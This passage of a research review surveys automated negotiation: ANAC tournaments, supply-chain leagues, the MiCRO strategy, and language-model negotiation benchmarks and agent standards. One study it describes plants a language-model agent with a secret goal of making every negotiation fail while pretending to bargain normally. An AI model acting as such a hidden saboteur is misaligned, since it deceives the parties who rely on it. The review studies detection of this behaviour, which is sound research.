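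The model also assumes that the shop pays the full cap whenever a seller accepts. If five hotels would accept €400 and one of them would take €320, a real agent might discover this by bargaining, which would make extra threads more valuable than the formula suggests. Xu and Zhu designed the planner to control language-model agents but didn't test it with any.

### What happens if sellers respond

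Some of these findings don't depend on how the sellers behave. Given the same pending deals, a look-ahead coordinator can't choose a worse set than a greedy one, because it compares all the sets. Under double acceptance, a buyer that has sent offers to two hotels gets both rooms only if it acknowledges both acceptances.

The findings about timing and toughness depend much more on scripted sellers. Nguyen and Jennings' buyer gains by holding out because many of their sellers lower their prices as the deadline approaches, regardless of what they might guess about the buyer's other options. The sellers in the simulations by Niu and colleagues also concede by formula. In *Bargaining Chips*, the advantage of deciding early depends on a fixed probability that offers expire. A hotel that noticed a buyer collecting acceptances might instead withdraw its offer sooner or save its best price for the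 end. Koça and colleagues give each program a deal from its seller's list instead of simulating bargaining. Williams and colleagues used the most independent opponents, though their authors had written them for talks with a single partner, and they left at random.

The results are also hard to combine. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* points out that the studies are difficult to compare because their protocols, terms and utility functions differ so much. For example, the 87% from Koça and colleagues and the 13–26% from Williams and colleagues measure different things in different markets.

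The number of threads probably depends most on how sellers react to being dropped. In Xu and Zhu's market with 20 sellers, the buyer contacts 14 and offers a price that each has a 15% chance of accepting. About 2.1 of them accept on average, and in 65% of orders at least two do, so a seller who accepts has about a 43% chance of getting the order. In the model, the buyer pays 5% of the average price for each cancellation, but the sellers' willingness to accept stays the same. Sellers who had been dropped several times might ask for a deposit or a higher price. The chance of acceptance would then fall below 15%, and the planner would have to recalculate the cap and the number of threads.

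## Tournaments between negotiating programs

Tournaments replace the scripted sellers of those simulations with programs that other people wrote to win. The main one is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which researchers have held every year since 2010. Teams submit code, and the organisers run the programs against one another in a round robin, across many scenarios with different issues and preferences. Each program has its own utility function but can't see its partner's. The organisers publish the code afterwards, so anyone can rerun the matches or add a new program. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition has grown from seven participants in 2010 to 142 researchers in 42 teams in 2025.

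A program's score is an average over the partners it met, so its rank depends on who else entered. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports three-party talks between several past winners. When the other two parties were copies of Atlas3, the 2015 winner, AgreeableAgent (the 2018 winner) scored 0.99 and PonPoko (the 2017 winner) scored 0.95. When the other two were copies of AgreeableAgent, the order reversed, with PonPoko scoring 0.92 and a third AgreeableAgent 0.82.

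### Several deals in sequence

The 2025 main league tested linked deals. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), one program acts as the centre agent and negotiates with several edge agents, one after another. Each negotiation follows the alternating-offers protocol, with a deadline of 10 to 1,000 rounds. Each edge agent's utility depends only on its own deal. Every program plays both roles, and its final score is the average of its mean score as centre agent and its mean score as edge agent.

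The organisers ran the negotiations in sequence to keep the problem manageable. The centre agent never has offers open with two partners at once, so it can't book two rooms by accident. But it has to accept or refuse each deal before the next partner makes an offer, and it can't cancel later.

In the *job hunt* scenario, the centre agent bargains with several employers over salary and the number of office days, and its score is the score of its best deal. In the *target quantity* scenario, a buyer wants exactly 10 units of a product, and its score falls towards 0 as its total moves away from 10. Each of four sellers would like to sell 4 units and can sell up to 5. The buyer could reach 10 with two deals for 5, or with deals for 4, 4 and 2.

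Seventeen teams entered, and the organisers chose 12 finalists in a qualifying tournament. The table combines the final scores with the qualifying order from ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025):

| Final place | Agent | Qualifying place | As centre | As edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | RUFL | 3 | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| 1 (tie) | SAC Agent | 1 | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| 3 | UfunATAgent | 11 | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |
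| 4 | A4E | 7 | 0.650 | 0.087 | 0.369 |
| 5 | Wagent | 12 | 0.610 | 0.090 | 0.350 |
| 6 | JeemNegotiator | 5 | 0.599 | 0.085 | 0.342 |
| 7 | Astrat3m | 6 | 0.594 | 0.088 | 0.341 |
| 8 | ProbaBot | 2 | 0.496 | 0.087 | 0.292 |
| 9 | SmartNegotiator | 9 | 0.490 | 0.077 | 0.283 |
| 10 | KDY | 4 | 0.434 | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| 11 | OzUAgent | 8 | 0.417 | 0.088 | 0.253 |
| 12 | CARC2025 | 10 | 0.363 | 0.094 | 0.229 |

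The two roles have equal weight, but the centre role decided the ranking because its scores varied more, from 0.36 to 0.73, while edge scores all fell between 0.06 and 0.09. The program with the best centre score had the worst edge score, and vice versa.

*Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025) reports that each finalist played about 43,000 times as centre and 246,000 times as edge, so luck in individual matches probably had little effect on the final scores. The rankings still changed sharply between qualifying and the final. The programs that came 11th and 12th in qualifying finished third and fifth, while those that came second and fourth finished eighth and tenth. The field had shrunk from 17 programs to 12 for the final, and the mix of scenarios may also have differed.

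### Planning for deals that haven't happened yet

When a centre agent considers a deal, it must assume something about the deals that might follow. ANAC's rules give the example of Claire, who wants dinner with two friends on different evenings and phones them in turn. Tuesday alone scores 0.7 for her, Monday alone 0.5 and Wednesday alone 0.4. Monday and Wednesday together score 0.9, but Tuesday with either of the others scores only 0.3.

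Aydoğan and colleagues sort the entries into three groups, which would handle Claire's first call differently:

- A *pessimistic* agent assumes it will make no further deals. It asks the first friend for Tuesday and gets 0.7.
- An *optimistic* agent assumes everything will go as planned. It asks for Monday, expecting to get Wednesday from the second friend. If the second friend can't come on Wednesday, it ends up with 0.5.
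- A *contingent* agent estimates the chances. If the second friend has a probability p of agreeing to Wednesday, Monday is worth 0.5 + 0.4p on average. The agent should ask for Monday if p is above 50% and for Tuesday if it is lower.

Planning ahead can mean refusing a deal that looks good. Suppose a buyer wants 10 units and scores 1 for getting exactly 10, losing 0.1 for each unit too many or too few. The first of two sellers makes a final offer of 6 units, which scores 0.6 if the buyer gets nothing else. The second has either 4 loose units or a case of 10 that it won't split. The buyer has to answer the first seller before learning which.

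If the buyer accepts the 6 units and the second seller has 4, the buyer gets exactly 10. If the second seller has a case, buying it would bring the total to 16, so the buyer stays at 6. The other branches of the tree work the same way:

| First offer | Second seller has 4 units | Second seller has a case of 10 | Average if a case is 50% likely | Average if a case is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
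| Accept | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Refuse | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Refusing is better when the chance of a case is above 60%. A pessimistic agent would never refuse, because it compares 0.6 with 0. An optimistic agent would be indifferent, since both choices can lead to a score of 1.

The table assumes that the second seller always agrees to sell. If talks with that seller might fail, accepting is safer because the buyer keeps its 6 units. With an 80% chance of a case, refusing is better only if the risk of failure is below 25%.

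A real tree has many more branches. Florijn and colleagues give the example of five partners with 1,000 possible outcomes each, which makes 10¹⁵ combinations. Aydoğan and colleagues write that the entrants' biggest challenge was running out of memory. Some programs sampled the combinations or used dynamic programming. Others adjusted their target after each deal, as a closed-loop coordinator does.

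### The two winners

Garrett Seo, Tri-an Nguyen and Xintong Wang built RUFL, which searches a tree like the one above. Each point in the tree stands for the deals made so far, and its branches are the possible results of the next negotiation. RUFL works backwards from the ends of the tree and scores each point as the weighted average of its branches' scores. When the tree is too big, RUFL stops at a set depth and scores each point there as a pessimistic agent would, assuming no more deals will follow.

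RUFL has no probabilities for the branches, so it derives their weights from its own scores with a *softmax* rule. A branch with value v gets a weight proportional to e^(v/T), where the designer chooses the "temperature" T. In the two-seller example, the second negotiation could end with no deal, 4 units or a case of 10. If the buyer has accepted the first offer, these branches score 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4. With T = 0.5, the weighted average is 0.79 for accepting and 0.78 for refusing, so an agent using this rule would accept the 6 units.

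It would do so even if the second seller almost certainly had a case, because the weights depend only on what the buyer wants to happen. At a very low temperature, the best branch gets nearly all the weight and the agent becomes optimistic, while at a very high one all branches count equally. Seo and colleagues also mention weights for an adversarial partner, which would presumably favour the branches that are worse for RUFL.

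Within each negotiation, RUFL rejects every offer and keeps asking for outcomes it likes, because there is no penalty for delay. Meanwhile, it records how much each of its partner's offers would be worth to it. It assumes that the partner concedes along a smooth curve and fits the curve to these values. At the last step, it proposes an outcome worth as much to it as the curve predicts the partner will concede by then. If two such programs met, neither would learn much from the other's offers, because both would hold out until the end.

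SAC Agent, by Hossein Savari's team at the University of Tehran, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. Its method, Soft Actor-Critic, rewards a program for high scores and for varied choices, so that it keeps exploring. SAC Agent concedes according to a time-based formula, and the trained model sets the speed.

SAC Agent and the third-placed UfunATAgent are both pessimistic. The results give little support for Aydoğan and colleagues' claim that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance. ProbaBot, which estimates the chances of future deals, came eighth.

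The scenarios may explain why pessimism hurt results so little. In the job hunt, a mediocre first deal never prevents a better one later, because only the best deal counts. In the target quantity example, no seller can sell more than 5 units, so a total of 10 is still possible after any first deal. Planning ahead matters more in Claire's case, where the pessimistic choice rules out the best outcome, and for a traveller who might spend too much of the budget on a flight. The final used a range of scenarios, and a breakdown by type would show whether the programs that looked ahead did better on the harder ones.

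### Buying and selling in a supply chain

In ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, each program manages a factory and bargains with many partners at once. *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes the simpler of the league's two tracks. Factories in one layer receive fixed amounts of raw material, turn it into an intermediate product and sell it to factories in a second layer, which have fixed orders for the final product. A simulation might last 100 days, with 20 rounds of negotiation each day.

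Each factory has a quantity to buy or sell that day, and it pays a penalty for any shortfall and a disposal cost for any leftover goods. Agreements are automatically binding. If a factory needs 10 units and asks three suppliers for 5 each, and each has a 60% chance of accepting, it gets exactly 10 units 43% of the time, 15 units 22% of the time, and 5 or none otherwise. If it asks only two suppliers, it never buys too much, but it gets 10 units only 36% of the time. The better choice depends on how the shortfall penalty compares with the disposal cost.

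In this *OneShot* track, goods last only a day, so earlier days affect each day's profit only through how the partners react. In the *Standard* track, factories can store goods and negotiate delivery dates, and many have to buy and sell at the same time. A program's score is its average profit over many simulations, and in the OneShot track the organisers leave out its highest and lowest results.

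These are the top scores from 2025:

| Track | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OneShot | CautiousOneShotAgent (2024 winner) | 1.0915 |
| OneShot | CostAverseAgent | 1.0896 |
| OneShot | Rchan | 1.0895 |
| OneShot | AlmostEqualAgent | 1.0892 |
| Standard | AS0 | 1.009 |
| Standard | PenguinAgent (2024 winner) | 0.992 |
| Standard | XenoSotaAgent | 0.960 |

The organisers declared the three new OneShot programs joint winners because only 0.0004 separated them. From 2020 on, every finalist had beaten the previous year's winner. In 2025, no new program beat the previous winner in the OneShot track, and only AS0 did in the Standard track.

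The winning programs relied mostly on rules about the business and did little modelling of their opponents. AS0 sets its minimum prices from expected manufacturing costs and storage fees, so that every contract should make a profit. CostAverseAgent tries to avoid losses, and AlmostEqualAgent shares the gains fairly evenly to reach agreements quickly. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that robustness and cost control often work better than complex opponent modelling in volatile markets.

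In the OneShot track, the price of a unit can take only two values, neighbouring whole numbers around the recent market price. Agents therefore gain very little from guessing a partner's lowest price, and most of the skill lies in matching quantities. A buyer in a real market, where a supplier's lowest price might be 20% below its first offer, could gain much more from a good model of the supplier.

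Scores at the top of the OneShot track were close again in 2026. In the 3,800 simulations in ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results*, LatticeOneshotAgent led with 10,575 points and SBDOneShot followed with 10,551. Chance could easily explain this 24-point gap, because each program's result varied by about 840 points between simulations, which leaves an uncertainty of about 43 points in an average over 380 results. Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent, two of the joint winners from 2025, placed third and fifth.

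The Standard track leaves more room for improvement. AS0, the 2025 winner, came tenth with 8,182 points, against 8,798 for the leader, HorizonAwareAgent. But scores there vary far more. In ANAC's *Tournament 19206 Results*, HorizonAwareAgent's scores in individual simulations ranged from −6,309 to 16,618 points. Its 245-point lead over second place was about as large as the uncertainty in its average, about 240 points.

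These are leaderboard runs, and the official 2026 competition had a different set of entrants. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) lists none of the top three programs from any leaderboard as official entrants.

### How far a simple rule can go

In 2022, Dave de Jonge introduced a strategy called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". It has no model of its opponent and no settings to tune. Before the talks, it sorts all possible contracts from best to worst by its own preferences. It then works down the list according to two rules:

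1. If its opponent has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has, MiCRO proposes the next contract on the list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
2. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst contract it is currently willing to propose, provided that this is no worse than its reservation value.

Suppose MiCRO's best contracts score 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, and each side has made two different offers. MiCRO will propose the third contract and accept anything worth at least 0.9. If its opponent then only repeats earlier offers, MiCRO stops conceding.

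MiCRO came ninth out of 19 in ANAC 2022 and second out of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 programs treated the choice of program as a game, with average scores from actual matches as the payoffs. It was an equilibrium for everyone to use MiCRO, and the analysis rated this the best equilibrium among the entries. MiCRO's ninth place therefore depended partly on the mix of programs that entered that year.

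Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among several parties. Their version concedes only when every other party has made at least as many different offers as it has, so a single stubborn party can't draw concessions from the rest. The first draft of this rule could deadlock. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all use it, and Ben has made one fewer different offer than the other two. Ana repeats an old offer. Ben prefers it to the next contract on his own list, so he accepts it instead of proposing something new. Carla rejects it and repeats an old offer. Nobody has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen in every round. Counting Ben's acceptance as a new offer solves the problem.

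They tested this version against three past winners on ten scenarios from 2015, with every combination of programs and preferences:

| Agent | Average score | Average score when it reached a deal | Share of talks with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 93% |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 90% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is small enough that chance might explain it. The evidence that all three parties using MiCRO is an equilibrium is much stronger. When the other two parties use MiCRO, a third MiCRO scores 0.837, while the next best choice, Atlas3, scores 0.759. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report only one other equilibrium, three copies of PonPoko. It is less certain because, when the other two parties use PonPoko, a third PonPoko beats MiCRO by only 0.0025, which is less than the uncertainty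 in the overall averages. A trio of AgreeableAgent, MiCRO and PonPoko misses being an equilibrium by only 0.0009.

MiCRO also does badly against some opponents. When it faces another MiCRO and a PonPoko, it scores 0.631, the lowest of the four programs, probably because three tough agents often fail to agree.

De Jonge concludes that the traditional ANAC scenarios may be too simple to show whether elaborate opponent models are worth having. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues argue that anyone testing a new strategy on such scenarios should at least compare it with MiCRO.

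MiCRO's success probably wouldn't carry over to linked items, because it needs a fixed ranking of every possible contract. The traveller's agent can't rank hotel rooms until the flight's price is settled, since both come out of the same budget. MiCRO would also concede too slowly on very large contracts. With 100,000 possible packages, it would still be in the top 1% of its list after 1,000 different offers, and two agents with opposed interests might reach the deadline without a deal.

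*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) criticises ANAC's format, describing each session as an isolated negotiation between two agents, or within a small fixed group, over one utility function. No later stage allows a deal to be discarded, and nobody systematically varies how many rivals compete on the same side. This description is accurate for the traditional scenarios but less so for the 2025 league, where the centre agent's score depended on several deals, or for the supply-chain league, where factories compete for partners. Agreements are still final in both leagues, so neither can show how a program would use a confirm message or a right to withdraw.

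### People at the table

In a pilot at the 2025 conference that hosted the competition, attendees could negotiate against the programs. They conducted 1,456 negotiations for a share of €1,000, bargaining over a trade based on the supply-chain league, survival tools on an island, or groceries. Aydoğan and colleagues report that two people won prizes but give no scores for people or programs, so their report doesn't show which side bargained better. The organisers turned the pilot into a full league in 2026.

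That year's main league went back to a single contract between two programs. Under ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), programs earn points for the deal and split one extra point according to how accurately each estimated the other's preferences. This scoring is meant to encourage programs to mislead each other. The supply-chain league was therefore the only one in 2026 built around linked deals.

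## Experiments with language-model negotiators and the standards that connect them

The programs in ANAC exchange offers as lists of values, so neither side can mistake an offer for an acceptance. Language models negotiate in ordinary sentences, so another program has to determine whether a message contains an offer, an acceptance or neither, and it can get this wrong.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods by free conversation and used software to search the messages for the word ACCEPT. The software found a deal in 27 of 30 conversations. An earlier version had found deals in only 70% of conversations. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the other three conversations, they found real agreements in two. In one, an agent had called a split "agreed-upon" without writing ACCEPT, and in the other, ACCEPT was on the same line as the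 numbers instead of on its own line. The third had no real agreement, because an agent had proposed a split and accepted it in the same message.

Under an alternating-offers protocol, an agent can accept only the other side's offer. Tournament software enforces this rule, but when language models negotiate with each other, it may be stated only in the prompt, or not at all.

Language-model agents are also cheap to copy, which makes the simultaneous acceptances in Xu and Zhu's model more likely.

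### A scored game for six parties

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a classroom exercise into a negotiation game that later studies have reused. A company wants to build something like an airport and needs the support of other parties, including a funder with a veto and groups that oppose the project. The six parties have to settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible packages. Each party has a secret score for every option, with a total of at most 100 for any package, and a minimum total it will accept. A package succeeds if at least five parties, including the company and the funder, reach their minimum, which is true of about 55 packages.

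The scores add up across issues, so the issues don't interact. The task is hard because each agent has to infer the others' scores from their messages. The agents take turns for 24 rounds, each seeing only the latest six messages. The company's agent then makes a final proposal that decides the outcome.

GPT-4 was the best model tested, but its success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which intermediate steps the prompt asked for. The best prompt told each agent to infer the others' preferences, choose a package and plan its next move. Without the instruction to infer preferences, success fell to 60%. Adding an instruction for each agent to recalculate its score for earlier proposals lowered success to 45%. Even with the best prompt, only 33% of the final packages satisfied all six parties. GPT-3.5 never did better than 20%, and 19–27% of its proposals were worth less to it than its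 own minimum.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these success rates are out of date. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated the experiments with smaller models such as GPT-4o mini. Albayaydh and Zhao cite it to warn that results from such games can depend on the model and the test setup.

### What A2A and MCP specify

Two standards now connect language-model agents to the outside world. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data, such as a booking database. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could find each other and hand over work. An introduction to A2A's version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after both standards, lists four kinds of object:

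- An *Agent Card* describes an agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A *Task* is a unit of work, with an ID, a state and a history.
- A *Message* consists of text, raw data, a web address or structured data.
- An *Artifact* is what the task produced.

The traveller's agent could read a hotel's Agent Card, open a task, exchange messages about the price and receive the booking as an artifact. The basic operations in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* include sending a message, looking up a task and cancelling one. None of these objects or operations makes an offer binding, holds it open until 15:00 or makes one deal conditional on another. Cancelling a task stops work, which is not the same as withdrawing from a deal.

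The specification also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or internal reasoning. This suits bargaining, because an agent can keep its reservation value private, but the traveller's agent can't check whether the hotel has promised the same room to someone else.

Two agents can add their own rules through optional protocol extensions, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists among the capabilities an agent can declare. Albayaydh and Zhao want to use such an extension to carry negotiation protocols.

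### Putting the bargaining rules back

One version of alternating offers has three types of message: an offer, an acceptance and an exit. An agent accepting an offer must specify which one. A program between the two agents checks each message and returns it to the sender if it breaks a rule, such as the rule that turn numbers must go up by one or that neither agent can move the deadline.

Two of the rules look wrong as written. One requires that the shares of each good the two agents currently ask for add up to no more than 100%. If both ask for 60% of a good, the program would have to reject the second offer, although most bargaining starts with incompatible demands like these. The other bars an agent from conceding two turns in a row without giving a reason. But conceding several times in a row is normal, and Dang and Huhns's proof that negotiations end relies on agents conceding in every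 round.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the approach on a version of the two-pie problem. There are 100 units each of two goods. One agent gets 2 points per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second, and the other agent's scores are the reverse. Giving each agent its favourite good yields 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% efficiency. They ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and rules:

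| Model | Rules | Deals | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after the check by hand) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
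| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The smaller model did about as well as an even split under all three sets of rules. Llama 4 Scout, the larger model, captured about a third of the possible gain from trading once it had a fixed format. Checking the messages made no clear difference to average efficiency for either model. It made the smaller model's results much more consistent, but the change in consistency for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance.

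The checks therefore restored the order of the talks but not the quality of the deals. A message can follow every rule and still propose an even split when a better trade exists. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the program also can't detect manipulation in a correctly formatted message.

The other main test was an auction with three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, because a bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and were exactly 90 only once. The bidder with the highest value still won every time.

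Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee doesn't automatically transfer to language models. More accurately, the guarantee held, but one of the models didn't follow the best strategy. The guarantee covers which bid is best, but no auction rule can make a model choose that bid. The model bid 75 for an item worth 90. Its rival bid 65, so the model still won and paid 65, and the mistake was harmless. If the rival had bid 80, the model would have lost an item it could have bought for 80.

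A third test was closer to bargaining over linked items. All three agents had to agree, within six rounds, on who would do each of five tasks, with 243 possible divisions. They succeeded once in 24 attempts before the researchers ran out of computing quota. A mistake in the set-up gave the agents the same strict format in every condition, so it is unclear whether the rules or the model caused the failures.

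Albayaydh and Zhao tested small models from one developer and never paired two different models against each other. The message format has no way to hold an offer open or to confirm several deals together, and two-phase commitment for a flight and a room would need both.

### One seller at a time or all at once

In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) tested larger models in more kinds of market. Their benchmark has 111 tasks with one or more buyers, sellers and products, in settings that range from selling used phones to selling a company. Buyers have a secret maximum price and sellers a secret minimum. Every message must contain a price, and the two sides reach a deal if they name the same price within 20 rounds. In most tests, the same model plays both sides.

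The overall score rewards a quick deal near the middle of the range. If a traveller would pay up to €500 for a room and the hotel would accept €400, a deal at €450 in the first round scores 100, and a deal at €420 scores 80. The buyer's own score is 72.5 at €450 and 89 at €420. An agent that bargains well for its user can therefore lower the overall score.

Liu and colleagues compared negotiating with partners one after another and negotiating with all of them at once:

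| Model | Overall score, sequential | Overall score, parallel | Buyer's score, sequential | Buyer's score, parallel | Deals, sequential | Deals, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.2 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 58.9 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 67% | 75% |
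| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 29.3 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 42% | 58% |

They conclude that running talks in parallel hardly matters for the strongest models but helps the weaker ones. The evidence that it helps weaker models is thin. The deal rates are consistent with only 12 tasks in each mode, which would mean Qwen made one more deal in parallel and Llama two. Each model ran each task only once. Gemini's overall score fell by 5.5 points in parallel, more than either weak model gained.

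The comparison also leaves out the main reasons for choosing one mode or the other. The score depends only on the price and the round, so a buyer gains nothing from coordinating two purchases and loses nothing by accepting two when it needs one. The comparison is evidence that strong models can keep several conversations separate, but weaker evidence that parallel talks are safe for a buyer with one budget.

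Prompts affected the results more than the order of the talks did. With Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and an aggressive seller, the overall score was 92.7 when the prompt described the buyer as budget-conscious and 44.1 when it described the buyer as a busy professional. The busy professional probably gave in too early.

In a later version, Liu and colleagues had agents negotiate contracts with terms besides price, each with its own private weight. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored about 42 out of 100. It did better in two-party talks (47.3) than in markets with several buyers or sellers (40.6), whereas in the first version most models scored higher in larger markets. The two versions' tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but every model left much of the possible joint gain unclaimed. The buyer can also address only one seller per turn, which makes it harder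 to collect several acceptances by accident.

### Deals that change the next deal

In AgenticPay, a deal with one partner doesn't change what another deal is worth. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, studied negotiations in which each binding commitment changes the situation for the next one. Their players are planning programs and programs trained by trial and error, not language models, but any agent buying linked items has to solve the same problem.

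Each player has a list of actions it can commit to, and it cannot take a commitment back. A goal requires certain commitments, often from several players. Each player has a positive or negative score for each goal, and all the players know one another's preferences. Some goals count in proportion to how many of their commitments are in place, while others count only when all of them are. On each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes a deal between the two of them. The players get their scores only at the end.

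The traveller's trip is an all-or-nothing goal that needs commitments from an airline and a hotel. Each deal involves only two players, so the traveller has to commit to one before the other. To decide whether to accept, the program needs an estimate of how the rest of the game will go. Benac and colleagues tried three:

- The *immediate* rule counts only the score at the current moment. It would refuse a flight that costs money before there is a room.
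- The *optimistic* rule assumes that the player will achieve its good outcomes anyway, so it looks mainly at what a deal could cost. It would also be reluctant to buy the flight.
- The *threat-aware* rule assumes that other players may bring about some of the bad outcomes whatever happens. It therefore accepts more short-term losses in order to secure progress early.

They tested the rules on generated games with ten players, five possible commitments each and 15 goals. That makes 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of commitments, or about 10¹⁵, too many for an exact solution. The table shows the total gain over having every player act alone. The generated games are those in which the players' interests often conflict:

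| Rule | Mixed scores | Mostly negative scores | Mostly positive scores | Climate games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 14.5 | 5.7 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| Optimistic | −14.5 | 12.4 | −260.5 | −82.7 |
| Threat-aware | −34.1 | −185.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |

A different rule performed best in each kind of generated game, and the wrong rule could leave players worse off than not negotiating. Learning didn't help either, as two programs that learned by playing the mixed games scored about 45 points lower than acting alone. In smaller games, where the researchers could compute the exact solution, errors generally grew with the share of all-or-nothing goals.

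The "real" data in the title are the climate games. Participants in a training exercise represented countries and wrote position papers, which GPT-5.2 helped turn into goals and commitments. The position papers are more realistic than random numbers, but they don't record what any government agreed to. There were only five such games, so the threat-aware rule's lead over the immediate one could be chance.

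### Trust that carries over

Deals can also affect each other through what the parties learn about one another. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five language-model agents play 20 games in a row. The games are based on those of Abdelnabi and colleagues. Each covers a new project with five issues and four options per issue, for 1,024 possible packages. The agents take turns proposing a package, and the others vote on it. A package passes with four votes out of five, counting the proposer's. One agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail and pretends to bargain normally.

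After each game, the agents rate one another from 0 to 1, and only these ratings carry over. In one method, an agent chooses its own criteria and combines its new rating with the old one. If its trust in a partner starts at 0.5 and it rates the partner's latest behaviour at 0.1, its trust becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Other methods use a fixed list of criteria or a formula that counts good and bad observations.

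By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in 82.5–100% of assessments. The table shows how often they reached a deal when they chose their own criteria, over 200 games per entry. A "hard bargainer" is an honest agent whose prompt tells it to hold out for more than its minimum:

| Model and group | No trust ratings | Ratings all fixed at 0.5, with advice | Ratings only | Ratings with advice |
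|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 36.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

The ratings alone didn't reliably increase the number of deals. Grok improved by 12 and 23 points when its prompt also explained how to use them. Fixed ratings with the same advice didn't produce these gains, so the agents needed both the information in the ratings and the instructions. When Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the ratings it had formed without advice and then added the advice, the deal rate in groups with one hard bargainer rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less.

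The agents couldn't choose their partners, although choosing partners is probably the easiest way to use trust. A traveller's agent that distrusted a hotel could contact another one. The results are more relevant to a seller that keeps losing orders because buyers collect several acceptances and confirm only one. A language-model seller might detect this pattern and still not change its offers unless its prompt instructed it to.

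### Failures of the model and failures of the rules

A high deal rate doesn't mean the deals are good. Sarker and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini without its reasoning mode, and it reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those deals an agent accepted less than its own minimum. With reasoning switched on, that share was about 15%. The user's software can prevent this error without a better model, because it knows the minimum and can block any acceptance below it, much as Xu and Zhu's design enforces a price cap outside the language model. For linked items, the check has to cover the total cost rather than each deal separately.

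Other failures depend on how the rules respond to a small mistake. In AgenticPay, Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach a deal in 54 of the 111 tasks. In 25 of those, the two prices had come within $5 of each other at some point. If the rules had closed such talks at the midpoint, the model's deal rate could have risen from 51% to 74%. A stronger model might exploit that rule by stopping $5 short every time, so the designer would have to keep the margin small compared with the price.

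The voting rule used by Sarker and colleagues makes a similar problem worse. Since the saboteur nearly always votes no, all four honest agents have to agree. If the three honest agents other than the proposer each independently accept a suitable proposal 60% of the time, all three accept only 22% of the time, while at least two accept 65% of the time. Requiring three votes instead of four would make deals much more likely, but it would let three agents impose terms on a fourth.

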